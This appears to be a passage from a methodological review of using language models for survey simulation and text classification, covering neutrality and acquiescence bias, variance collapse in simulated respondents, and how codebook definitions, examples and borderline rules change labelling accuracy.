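Newer models also have answering habits that people do not share. People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, for the same habit, using classification questions about legal texts. In English, he changed a choice between two named options into a yes-or-no question about the first, so that "no" meant the second. The models then chose the second option between 31% and 203% more often. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means. But when he asked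 whether the model disagreed with the first option, so that "no" meant the first, all five models chose that option less often than when it was named. Both wordings moved the models towards the second option, which looks more like a habit of rejecting the suggested answer than a preference for a word. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

### What a midpoint can mean

A middle answer to an opinion question can have at least four meanings. Suppose a survey asks residents about a proposed bypass, and four choose "neither support nor oppose". The first would accept a smaller road and holds a moderate position. The second finds the arguments on both sides equally strong and is undecided. The third would never use the road and is indifferent. The fourth works for the building contractor and is unwilling to say. A researcher who records all four answers as 3 on a scale from 1 to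 5 treats all four residents as moderates.

The wording of a middle option can rule out some of these meanings. The questions in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* include very different kinds of middle option. "Kept about as is" is a definite position on the size of the military, and "about half" is an estimate of how many neighbours share one's politics. "Neither favor nor oppose" could have any of the four meanings. An average over 126 such questions mixes these cases.

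Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, draw on research with human respondents to argue that a middle category is no substitute for an explicit option not to answer. In their own test, models responded to political statements in free text, and a second model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or disagreement, or into "prefer not to answer". The untuned versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model often avoided taking a position. A scale with a neutral option might have recorded the same behaviour as moderate opinion. However, the sorting scheme had no category for moderate views, so the second model had to count a balanced response either as a refusal or as mild agreement or disagreement.

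Quality scores are similarly ambiguous. An essay may receive a 3 because it is mediocre throughout, because it combines a strong argument with poor grammar, or because the rater is unsure. Asking a model the same question many times can help identify uncertainty, which may make its answers vary. But a model trained to avoid a topic could choose the midpoint every time, just as a model simulating a moderate person would.

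### Simulated respondents

To simulate a survey, researchers describe a person's age, job, religion and other traits in the prompt and have the model answer as that person. Many call this silicon sampling. Researchers have disputed the results from the start. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) contrasts early work by Argyle and colleagues, which reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys, with Bisbee and colleagues' finding that simulated answers can misrepresent how much people differ. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) uses the term "variance collapse" for simulated answers that are less spread out than real ones.

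A model can easily lose the spread in people's answers by giving the most likely answer for each description, which removes the differences among people who fit the same description. Minority labels disappeared in the same way when each unclear post received its most likely label.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared GPT-5.4's simulated survey answers with the real answers of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey. They described each person with 14 demographic variables and ran each description 30 times, both with the questions in separate requests and with all of them in a single request. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce or theft can be justified. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question. On average, their standard deviation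 was 24% of the human figure with separate requests and 23% with a single request.

These percentages probably exaggerate the loss. For dodging fares on public transport, the version with separate requests had a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.38. Whole-number answers with that mean must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50, so the reported figure cannot describe individual answers. Lam and colleagues most likely averaged the 30 runs for each person before they measured the spread, which removes most of the variation between runs. If the demographic variables explained a tenth of the variation in people's views, even a perfect simulation would have only about 36% of the human standard deviation after this averaging (√(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 30) = 0.36).

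On eight questions the simulated answers did not vary at all, which averaging does not explain. Seven of the questions asked about acts such as theft, bribery and terrorism, and every simulated person called each act "never justifiable", the lowest point on a scale from 1 to 10. On the eighth, every simulated person agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. The real respondents differed on all eight. The lack of variation therefore left the simulated answers at an endpoint, which is the opposite of endpoint avoidance.

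On several of these questions, the model presumably gave the most common human answer and left out minority answers, but on others its typical answer was wrong. People in Singapore mostly disagreed that immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, with a mean of 0.52 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), while the simulated means were 1.76 and 1.30. The model's answers on homosexuality preserved the most variety, with 70% and 66% of the human standard deviation, but they were more accepting than people's.

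The immigration scale also shows how an ambiguous midpoint makes averages hard to interpret. Its middle option is "hard to say", which Lam and colleagues coded as 1, halfway between disagreement and agreement. A mean of 1 could therefore come from a population in which everyone finds the question hard to answer, or from one split evenly between firm agreement and firm disagreement.

A simulation can also match the answers to each question and still fail to produce realistic respondents. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how well simulated respondents covered the range of real ones, considering each person's answers together. None of the models matched the coverage of a human sample on either of two surveys. Under the main settings, they all did worse than a simple procedure that draws each answer independently of the others.

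The narrow spread of simulated answers may depend partly on training. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes work in which simulated samples came closer to real ones after researchers trained models on the distributions of answers in international surveys. This training gives the model information about how people differ, which a prompt describing one person at a time leaves out.

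## How written category descriptions change the classification

The usual remedy for neutrality bias is to replace a bare list of labels with category descriptions, which state in the prompt what belongs in each category, what does not, and how to decide borderline cases. Descriptions can raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points when the label names alone convey little about the categories. There is much less evidence that they also reduce excess neutral answers, and some descriptions are written to increase neutral answers.

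### The parts of a category description

A full description can have six parts, each aimed at a different kind of error.

A category description states what the label measures, which should help the model judge the same thing the human coders judged. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, tested three prompts with three models on 2,390 tweets about politicians that people had labelled as support, opposition or no opinion. One prompt described stance, another described emotional tone, and the third asked for "sentiment" without defining it. With every model, the stance prompt matched the human labels best, followed by the undefined prompt and then the tone prompt. A calmly worded attack on a politician is neutral in tone but not in stance, so a model that judges tone can correctly label it neutral and still disagree with the coders.

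A list of inclusions names texts that belong in a category even though the category's name does not suggest them, which should reduce misses. For example, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes the "budget" category in a collection of scanned documents as including cheque stubs and requests for campaign contributions. For a stance category, the list might include sarcasm and replies that agree with an opponent, since models often overlook positions that a writer only implies.

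Exclusions in a category description rule out texts that merely resemble the category, which should reduce false positives. For example, Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes "coaching" in a way that excludes sports coaching and business advice. Exclusions can also enlarge the residual category, because it receives the texts that fit no named category.

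Borderline rules specify which category to choose when two seem to fit. They should reduce errors that occur mostly in one direction between two categories, such as labelling mildly worded opposition "neutral". A rule to choose "neutral" when in doubt would make that error more common.

Worked examples show where the coders drew a boundary that is hard to put into words. They should reduce errors near that boundary if they include cases from both sides of it.

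A positive test for the residual category states what a text must contain to belong there, instead of what it lacks. For "neutral", the test might be that the post gives information about the road without judging it. This should stop the model from putting every text it is unsure about in that category. Anthropic's description of "other" is only partly a positive test. It covers conversations that fit no other category, but adds two examples of what belongs there: requests for technical help and requests for help writing comforting messages to other people.

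### One post under two prompts

The two prompts below are invented, as are the probabilities that follow. The first gives only the task and the labels:

> Classify the stance of this post towards the planned bypass road. Answer with one label: for, against or neutral.

The second contains all six parts:

> Classify whether the writer wants the planned bypass road built. Judge the position, not the tone.
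>
> for: The writer wants the road built. Include complaints about delays to the work. Exclude praise for the council that does not extend to the road.
>
> against: The writer does not want the road built. Include sarcasm and complaints about the road's cost, route or effects. Exclude posts that only quote an opponent.
>
> neutral: The post gives or asks for information about the road without judging it, or gives both sides equal weight.
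>
> If a post judges the road but its side is unclear, choose the side the wording supports better. Do not choose neutral because you are unsure.
>
> Examples: "About time they started digging" is for. "Lovely, another roundabout" is against. "Does the route cross Mill Lane?" is neutral.

With the first prompt, the model gives the post "Ten years of lorries through the village, and now this" a probability of 0.41 for "neutral", 0.38 for "against" and 0.15 for "for". Suppose that 0.31 of the 0.41 comes from doubt about which side the writer takes, and 0.10 from the possibility that the post is a plain report. Under the second prompt, doubt about the side is no longer a reason to answer "neutral". If the model divides the 0.31 between the two sides in proportion to their existing probabilities, "against" rises to 0.60 and "for" to 0.24, while "neutral" falls to 0.10, so the answer changes from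 "neutral" to "against". The post about the council's vote on Tuesday meets the test for "neutral" and keeps its label.

The new label is better only if it matches how the coders labelled such posts. "And now this" could express dismay at the bypass or relief that it is coming at last. If the coders labelled such posts "neutral" because they couldn't tell which side the author was on, the second prompt has replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The example also assumes that the model's definition adherence is high, meaning that it applies the supplied definition instead of its own understanding of the label word. Researchers can check this by swapping the definitions of two labels.

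### From a bare cue to a full codebook

Some prompts in published experiments don't state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) calls such prompts underspecified. For a film review, an underspecified prompt might be the review followed by the word "Sentiment:". The paper compares underspecified prompts with prompts that state the task and list the labels, using ten versions of each on three text-classification datasets and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

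With the underspecified prompts, the labels often had extremely small probabilities, so tiny differences between them decided the answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy between prompt versions averaged 20–30% for underspecified prompts and 2–3% for the fuller ones. On news topics, though, the fuller prompts sometimes scored lower, mostly with base models.

Adding two worked examples per category was the most consistent remedy. Zhao and colleagues' method of correcting the probabilities with an empty text was somewhat less reliable, and combining the two added little. Examples and the correction therefore seem to address the same problem. Pecher and colleagues count Zhao's prompts among the underspecified ones, so part of the label bias in that early work may have come from prompts that gave too little information about the task. None of the three text-classification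 datasets had a neutral category, so the results do not show how fuller instructions affect that label.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested much longer descriptions. Their shortest prompts already stated the task and the labels, and their longest contained codebooks of 1,000 to 1,500 words that researchers had written for human coders. The three tasks came from economics experiments. In one, the model classified 1,494 chat statements as promises or empty talk. In the other two, it rated how many steps of strategic reasoning each message showed, from 0 to 3 for 493 messages about a voting game and from 0 to 5 for 851 messages about coordination games.

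The full instructions typically had 6 to 15 points per category, covering what to include, edge cases and boundary rules. The full prompts also explained the game and, for the two strategic-reasoning tasks, the theory behind the levels. Çelebi and Penczynski sent about 703,000 requests to four models to test different combinations of these components. The table gives the accuracy of GPT 5.4, the strongest of the four overall. Some of the figures were calculated from the published gains.

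| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instructions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One-line instructions, with reasoning | 82.7% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| One-line instructions and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full instructions and context | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full instructions and context, with reasoning | 73.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Full instructions, context and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

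Full instructions and context raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the two strategic-reasoning tasks but by only 1 point on promises, which was not significant. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the difference to training, which covers everyday words like "promise" but gives a model little basis for interpreting "level 2" without the theory that defines it. The other three models also gained more on strategic reasoning (16 to 33 points) than on promises, where changes ranged from a 4.3-point loss to a 3.4-point gain.

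Examples alone also produced large gains. On promises, 21 examples raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and on the voting game, 13 examples raised it slightly more than the full instructions did. In the coordination games, where the codebook had only five examples for six levels, the full instructions worked better than the examples alone.

Extra reasoning did not replace the missing information. With one-line instructions, it helped on two tasks but lowered accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points, perhaps because the model inferred its own definitions of the levels. With the full instructions, extra reasoning made no significant difference for GPT 5.4, although the three other models still gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on promises.

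The promise task is probably the better guide to stance labelling, because "neutral" is also a familiar word whose exact boundary depends on the coders. Well-chosen examples might therefore help more than a longer definition. Full instructions even lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy on promises, from 82.7% to 73.0%, when the model reasoned before answering. The written rules may have led the model to place the boundary differently from the coders, and the examples may then have corrected this.

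Lengthening the codebooks by 50% to 275% made no significant difference for GPT 5.4, whether the added text was relevant or irrelevant, so length alone does not explain the gains. Smaller models could do worse with more text. In the voting game, they did best with full category instructions and little or no background on the game and the theory.

Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that these results come from favourable conditions. The codebooks were unusually precise, the messages kept to a narrow subject, and the reference labels covered only statements on which two coders had agreed. The coders' agreement on promises was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (read in the same way as Cohen's kappa). The sample therefore left out many of the borderline cases in which a model is most likely to fall back on a default, and which borderline rules are written to address.

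### Generic definitions and definitions fitted to the data

A researcher can take a definition from a dictionary or write one after studying how coders used the category. Larson and Leach compared the two in their audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Its creators never published definitions of its 16 categories, which include "letter", "invoice" and "budget". Larson and Leach wrote their own after reviewing 1,000 labelled pages from each.

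Four models received the text of 38,377 test pages with one of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the category names. The second added generic definitions, defining "budget", for example, as an estimate of expected income and expense. The third added definitions fitted to the collection, which listed the kinds of document in each category, such as business cards under "resume" and press releases under "presentation".

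| Model | Names only | Generic definitions | Fitted definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 55.1% | 54.6% |

Generic definitions made no measurable difference for the two most accurate models and lowered the accuracy of the other two. Fitted definitions helped three of the four. Both kinds of definition were similar in length, so Larson and Leach conclude that the gain came from information about the collection.

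A second test, on 1,001 documents from other sources, supports this. The fitted definitions changed accuracy by −3.8 to +0.5 points compared with category names alone, and only the largest change, Qwen's 3.8-point loss, was significant by itself. A description that fits one collection may therefore be useless or harmful in another, even when the category names are the same.

The fitted definitions drew on 16,000 labelled pages, so they conveyed some of the same information that worked examples would. They mainly listed what each category includes and its typical features, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether exclusions or rules for borderline cases help.

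Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CALICO*, studied borderline rules more directly. They had GPT-5.4-mini label messages from conversations with AI companions, using prompts that their system generated from a codebook. For each of two expert coders, a program then turned the model's errors on messages that the coder had labelled into general rules about the boundaries between labels. On four questions about how much users disclosed about themselves, the rules raised the model's average agreement with the first coder on new messages from 58.5% to 71.5%, and with the second from 56.1% to 63.5%.

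The rules largely captured each coder's habits. The two coders agreed on how intimate a disclosure was in only 34.8% of messages. Labels from the prompt tuned to the first coder matched that coder's on 75.2% of test messages, but matched the second coder's on only 41.0%. Labels from the prompt tuned to the second coder matched that coder's on 71.4% and the first coder's on 51.4%. The test had only 35 messages, but the differences were large.

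If two coders disagree about how much evidence a text needs to be labelled "for" or "against", rules based on one coder's labels will reproduce that coder's threshold. The share of texts labelled neutral could then change without the labels becoming more accurate by anyone else's standard. The coders need to agree on rules for borderline cases before their codebook can serve as a prompt for the whole project.

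### Definitions and examples added in steps

Descriptions bring much smaller gains on some tasks. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, used 263 comments by computer science students who had looked for security flaws in pieces of software. For each comment, four models decided whether each of nine codes applied, such as "Potential exploit is mentioned" or "Unclear answer". Camporese and colleagues added information to the prompt in steps and measured agreement with the human annotators by Cohen's kappa:

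| Information in the prompt | Kappa | Share of human-assigned codes found | Share of the models' codes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the codes | 0.37 | 51% | 63% |
| Definitions added | 0.42 | 56% | 67% |
| Other annotators' labels added | 0.35 | 54% | 59% |
| Contrasting examples with explanations added | 0.42 | 58% | 68% |

The gain from definitions was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding labelled comments from the other annotators lowered agreement again. The last prompt included pairs of similar comments with opposite labels and explained the difference. This was the only step that raised agreement significantly, but only back to the earlier level. A few examples that show the reason for a boundary may therefore be more useful than a large set of unexplained ones.

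These figures also give a rough idea of how often the models used the default answer, that a code did not apply. Dividing the share of the annotators' codes that the models found by the share of the models' codes that were correct estimates how many codes the models assigned for each one the annotators assigned. This ratio is 0.81 with names alone and 0.84 with definitions, which suggests that the models assigned too few codes and that definitions barely changed that. The estimate is rough because the published shares are averages over codes of very different frequency.

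The code for unclear answers was among the hardest for the models. Even with the final prompt, and on comments where the human annotators and reviewers agreed, kappa was 0.00 for GPT-5, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.41 for Qwen3-Max and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The codebook defined the code only as "Unclear answer" and gave the single word "Address." as an example. Without a criterion for what counts as unclear, a model has to set its own threshold for how much a comment can leave unsaid.

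### A rule that sends unclear texts to "neutral"

Anthropic deliberately used a rule that favours "neutral" when it studied how people's mood changed during conversations with Claude. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Anthropic instructed the model to ignore the topic and consider only expressed feelings, such as joy, relief, sadness or anger. The last rule in the prompt was to choose "neutral" if the text contained no clear signs of feeling.

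The rule suits that purpose because a user who asks a factual question about an illness has not expressed distress, but a model that guessed from the subject might rate the message as negative. Extra neutral labels then result from what the researchers chose to measure.

The same labels would be misleading as a measure of opinion. Anthropic also tested the prompt on 1,000 film reviews whose reference labels were positive or negative, and the model rated 116 of them (11.6%) neutral. Anthropic counted these neutral answers as positive and reported an accuracy of 92.4%. If they all counted as errors, accuracy would be between 80.8% and 88.4%, depending on how many of the 116 reviews had a positive reference label.

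Anthropic's researchers found that most disagreements with the reference labels came from a difference in definition. The prompt defined the categories by emotional tone, while the reference labels recorded the overall attitude to the subject. All 116 neutral answers were wrong by the reference labels, but many may have been right by the prompt's definition. Anthropic does not report results without the last rule, so it is unclear how many neutral answers the rule caused.

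The rule also affects how to read the study's main result. "Neutral" was both the category for texts without clear feeling and the midpoint of the scale, so a conversation that expressed no emotion at its start or end counted as showing no change. "No change" was the most common result, and it may include both users who expressed stable feelings and users who expressed none.

### Higher accuracy and fewer neutral answers

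A description can raise accuracy without reducing excess neutral answers. If a model confuses "for" with "against" in ten posts and a better definition corrects all ten, accuracy rises but the neutral total stays the same. Neutral answers can also become rarer without accuracy improving. In the confusion matrix for the 100 bypass posts, the model was right on 80 and labelled 43 neutral, while the coders labelled only 25 neutral. Suppose a new description correctly moves ten opposing posts from "neutral" to "against" but also wrongly moves ten neutral posts there. The neutral total falls to 23, close to the correct 25, but accuracy remains at 80%. The model now labels 67 posts "against" instead of the correct 60.

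Accuracy figures such as those of Çelebi and Penczynski cannot distinguish these cases. They report how often the models were right, but not which category the models favoured. "Empty talk" is the residual category in their promise task, so it would have helped to report the share of statements each model put there, with and without the full instructions.

Of these comparisons, only Larson and Leach's measures how often models choose a residual option with and without descriptions of the other categories. They added "none of the above" to each of their three prompts and tested the models on 2,909 documents that belonged in none of the 16 categories. Each prompt included an instruction not to choose the new option merely because of uncertainty between two categories. The table shows the share of documents that each model rejected, either by choosing "none of the above" or by inventing a label.

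| Model | Names only | Generic definitions | Fitted definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2% | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.2% | 64.1% | 50.7% |

The correct answer for every document was "none of the above", but all four models chose it too rarely, which is the opposite of neutrality bias. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly assigned more than 90% of the documents to a category. Every prompt warned against choosing "none of the above" out of uncertainty. This warning may have contributed, but its effect cannot be isolated without a prompt that omits it.

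Generic definitions increased rejections for all four models. Fitted definitions increased them for two models but reduced them for Mistral and Qwen, by 11.5 points in Qwen's case. Longer lists of inclusions may have given these two models more ways to match a document to a named category. But the prompts with definitions also briefly described "none of the above", so the results don't isolate the effect of describing the named categories.

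No document in this test belonged in a named category, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Larson and Leach did not test these prompts on ordinary pages from the collection, where each rejection would have been an error. The higher rejection rates with generic definitions could therefore mean that the models got better at identifying unsuitable documents, or that they became more likely to reject any document.

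## Where category descriptions fail and what they cost

A category description can fail because the model does not apply it, because it omits a rule that matters, or because it replaces excess neutral labels with false positives in other categories. Accuracy can rise despite any of these failures.

### When the model does not apply the description

A model may choose the correct label from the category's name alone, so a correct label does not prove that it used the definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models use definitions by rearranging codebooks for American protests (8 categories), political violence in Pakistan (12) and election manifestos (49). In each rearrangement, they moved every definition, along with its clarifications and examples, to a different label. If the definition of a riot is under "assassination",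 a model that follows the codebook should label a report of a riot "assassination".

Mistral-7B seldom did so. The table shows averages over ten rearrangements, each tested on 1,000 texts per codebook:

| Codebook | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
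| Manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Random guessing would have matched the moved definition in 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of cases, so Mistral's definition adherence was not far from chance. Even a model that always followed the definitions would have scored well below 100%, because it would still have misclassified some texts. With the definitions under their proper labels, Mistral's F1 was only 0.64, 0.55 and 0.42. The moved definitions still affected its answers. On political violence, two thirds of its labels matched neither the moved definition nor the original label.

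The larger Llama-3.3-70B, tested on 200 texts per codebook with one rearrangement, followed the definition in 24.5% of cases for protests, 24.5% for political violence and none for manifestos. Fine-tuning two smaller models on texts with the usual labels strengthened the old associations. Agreement with the original labels rose by 5 to 29 percentage points, while adherence to the definitions rose reliably in only one of six comparisons, by 2 points.

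The same codebooks could still help when each definition was paired with its correct label. Compared with a bare list of labels, they raised F1 on political violence by 10 points for Mistral and 11 for Llama-3.3-70B. On manifestos, Llama gained 3 points and Mistral gained nothing, and neither model gained on protests. A definition can therefore add useful information when it agrees with the label word, even if the model follows the word when the two conflict.

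Researchers rarely need to redefine labels the way the test does. Someone coding posts about the bypass road does not need "against" to mean "for", but may need "neutral" to exclude sarcastic posts. A model could fail to follow the first definition and still follow the second. As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, their test does not measure whether models can learn new category boundaries. They also used older open models, so their percentages are a poor guide to how current commercial models perform.

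Models do respond to more realistic changes. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev and Vergani (2026) had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, such as hate speech and terrorism. Switching to a competing definition always changed more labels, on average, than paraphrasing the original did. But a changed label may not be the one the new definition requires.

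Many errors also remain after the prompt is improved. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments labelled for toxicity or hate speech. Definitions, worked examples and automatic prompt refinement corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models made when given the category name alone. They corrected 20.8% of the errors in which the model reported more than 90% confidence. Some of the uncorrected errors may be defensible answers that the human coders did not choose.

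Halterman and Keith (2024) had raised these doubts earlier in *Codebook LLMs*, which proposed seven checks. One check swapped the labels, and they ran it on the codebook on political violence with Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Another replaced the label names with codes such as "LABEL_1". Both changes made the models less accurate. A third check added a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, then added such mentions to some of the texts. To pass, a model had to answer correctly with and without the rule, and with and without the mentions. Both models did poorly. In one comparison, after the researchers had removed the clarifications and examples, Mistral did better without the definition than with it.

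Models can also be sensitive to features of a codebook that should not matter, such as the order of its entries. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sorting political events into 15 categories. A codebook with definitions, examples and boundary rules raised the average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of its entries changed 21.2% of the labels, while accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%. Many of these labels were probably borderline, like those that changed when Li and Fang raised the temperature.

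Worked examples may make a new definition more effective. In a further test, Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the moved definitions together with the coded texts most similar to the one it had to label. F1 against the new labels was about 0.02 when these examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when they carried the new ones. A researcher who redraws the boundary of "neutral" should therefore also relabel the examples in the prompt.

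### When the description is wrong or incomplete

A model that applies the description also reproduces its mistakes. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. They argue that human coders used to expose gaps by asking, for example, whether a strike counts as a protest. A language model usually returns a plausible label instead of a question.

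They simulated the consequences for a study of how protests affect an outcome such as votes against the government. In the simulated data, peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent events a strong negative one. The complete codebook excluded violence by protesters, while the incomplete one did not mention it. Each of 250 runs combined 10,000 model labels with 1,000 labels from experts who applied the codebook without error.

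With the complete codebook, a statistical correction based on the expert labels gave unbiased estimates. With the incomplete one, the estimates stayed biased, and a more accurate model made them more precise without reducing the bias. Suppose, for example, that three quarters of the events coded as protests are peaceful and raise the outcome by 1 point, while the rest are violent and lower it by 5. The average effect is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, so protests appear to lower the outcome, even though the peaceful protests the researcher wanted to study raise it.

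The expert labels cannot correct this error because the experts used the same faulty codebook. The same problem affects neutral labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts about the bypass share a link to the opposition campaign without comment. The researcher regards sharing the link as opposition, but the codebook does not cover it, so both the experts and the model label all 100 posts "neutral". Because the two sets of labels agree on these posts, subtracting the average difference between them leaves the share of "against" 10 points too low.

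The simulation used generated data instead of texts, and its result follows from its assumptions. It shows that an omitted rule can make the correction fail, but not how often this happens in practice. Halterman and Keith also assume that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label, which may be unrealistic for sarcastic or mixed posts.

Some published codebooks leave out rules that their coders used. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for politicians' statements about European Union summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A language model prompted with a codebook also has only the published text. Even when a prompt describes every label, it can still produce a neutrality bias if some descriptions are much narrower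 than others, as happened with the Weibo prompt that illustrated the two partisan labels with slang.

### When the correction overshoots

One way to reduce excess neutral labels is to require less evidence for the other categories. *MoPrO-SD* (2026) presents a method for rewriting stance prompts automatically. Under its prompt, the model labels a tweet "against" if the tweet openly opposes the target or uses language that frames the target negatively. The second criterion should catch indirect opposition, but it could also catch a tweet that only reports someone else's criticism.

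Whether such a rule helps depends on the collection. Suppose a new description of "against" cuts the miss rate from 40% to 10% but raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 15%. The table applies these rates to two invented collections of 1,000 posts, in which every post is either neutral or against the bypass.

| | Campaign page | Council news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing posts according to coders | 600 | 200 |
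| Opposing posts labelled "neutral", old → new | 240 → 60 | 80 → 20 |
| Neutral posts labelled "against", old → new | 8 → 60 | 16 → 120 |
| Total labelled "against", old → new | 368 → 600 | 136 → 300 |
| Accuracy, old → new | 75.2% → 88.0% | 90.4% → 86.0% |

On the campaign page, the new description gives the right total. On the news feed, it turns an undercount of 64 into an overcount of 100, because the feed has four times as many neutral posts as opposing ones. A researcher who tested the description only on the campaign page would not see the problem.

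Casanova and colleagues measured this kind of shift by giving models a definition from a different dataset. Two narrow definitions of hate speech, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of comments flagged by 7 and 12 points. Two broad definitions of toxicity raised it by 9 and 13 points. The paper defines these figures as differences from the reference share, but its results use each dataset's own definition as the zero point, so the figures may instead be differences from the share flagged under that definition.

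Average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the models received, so it did not show when a definition was making labels worse. Mistral-Small-24B, the model that prompts corrected most readily, fixed 73.7% of its errors under one narrow definition, but it also changed as many as 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones, depending on the definition. The model had been right on 78% of comments, so if both figures belong to the same definition, about 16 in every 100 labels would improve and about 16 would get worse, leaving accuracy roughly unchanged.

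The clearest measured example involving a residual category comes from Tai and Li. The summit codebook has four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and "Descriptive", which covers statements that assign neither credit nor blame. In a development sample with 50 "Descriptive" statements, Llama-3.3-70B gave 70 statements that label. Tai and Li traced the excess to a rule that classified statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as "Descriptive", even when they credited someone. They revised the rule to cover only statements that credit no specific actor.

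They then tested the revision on 321 new statements. The published rates imply that the number of statements wrongly labelled "Descriptive" fell from about 48 to 36. However, the number of "Descriptive" statements that received another label rose from 33 to 41. Overall, the model labelled about nine more statements correctly.

But this sample contained roughly equal numbers of the three larger categories, while "Descriptive" makes up 60.5% of the full collection. If the error rates stayed the same there, the formula for prevalence error would give:

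before the revision: 0.22 × 0.395 − 0.33 × 0.605 = −0.11

after the revision: 0.16 × 0.395 − 0.41 × 0.605 = −0.18

The model would therefore have underused "Descriptive" by 11 points even before the revision, which would have widened the gap to 18 points and lowered accuracy by at least half a point. These are rough figures from a small sample, but they show how a balanced test sample can make a model seem to overuse a label that it would underuse in the full collection.

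Information other than a category description can have a similar effect. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) tested adding other tweets by the same user to the prompt. On a Covid-19 dataset, more than 90% of the answers that became wrong were "against" or "favor", though some of these may be switches between the two sides rather than neutral tweets misread as taking a side. On another dataset the share was 72–76%, only slightly above the two thirds expected if answers were spread evenly over the three labels.

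### What longer descriptions cost

The model normally has to process the codebook again for every text. In their earlier paper, Halterman and Keith counted 721 tokens for the protest codebook, 2,083 for political violence and 5,145 for manifestos. The typical manifesto sentence had only 16 words. Labelling 10,000 such sentences one at a time would mean processing more than 51 million codebook tokens, unless the software can process the codebook once and reuse the result.

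Extra detail can also reduce accuracy. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, smaller models sometimes did worse with longer prompts, and larger models can too. When Mishra and colleagues added the codebook to a prompt that already contained label names and similar coded examples, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score fell by 3 points on manifestos and 5 on protests.

Repeated revision can fit a description to the texts used to test it. *MoPrO-SD* shows a language model earlier prompts with their F1 scores and asks it to write a better one. This can reward wording that helps on the scored tweets but not on others. Even careful revision by hand may appear to help more on the development sample than on new texts. When Tai and Li revised the codebook on political violence, F1 for its residual category, "Other", rose by 0.16 on the sample they had used to diagnose the faults and by 0.11 on new reports.

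Whoever writes a category description decides where the category's boundaries lie. Halterman and Keith compared four established codebooks for protests. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another sets no minimum and includes such violence. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows could therefore be labeled a protest in one dataset and not in the other, and neither definition is more accurate in general. Mamaev and Vergani recommend reporting how much the labels change under a competing definition and how much they change under a paraphrase.

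### Finding and repairing faults

Tai and Li propose a five-step audit. The researcher first has a model label a development sample and looks for categories with an unusually low F1 or a large gap between misses and false alarms. A confusion matrix then shows which categories the model mixes up. For each frequent confusion, the researcher reads five to ten texts and decides on the cause. The researcher then rewrites only the faulty parts of the codebook and tests each revision on new texts.

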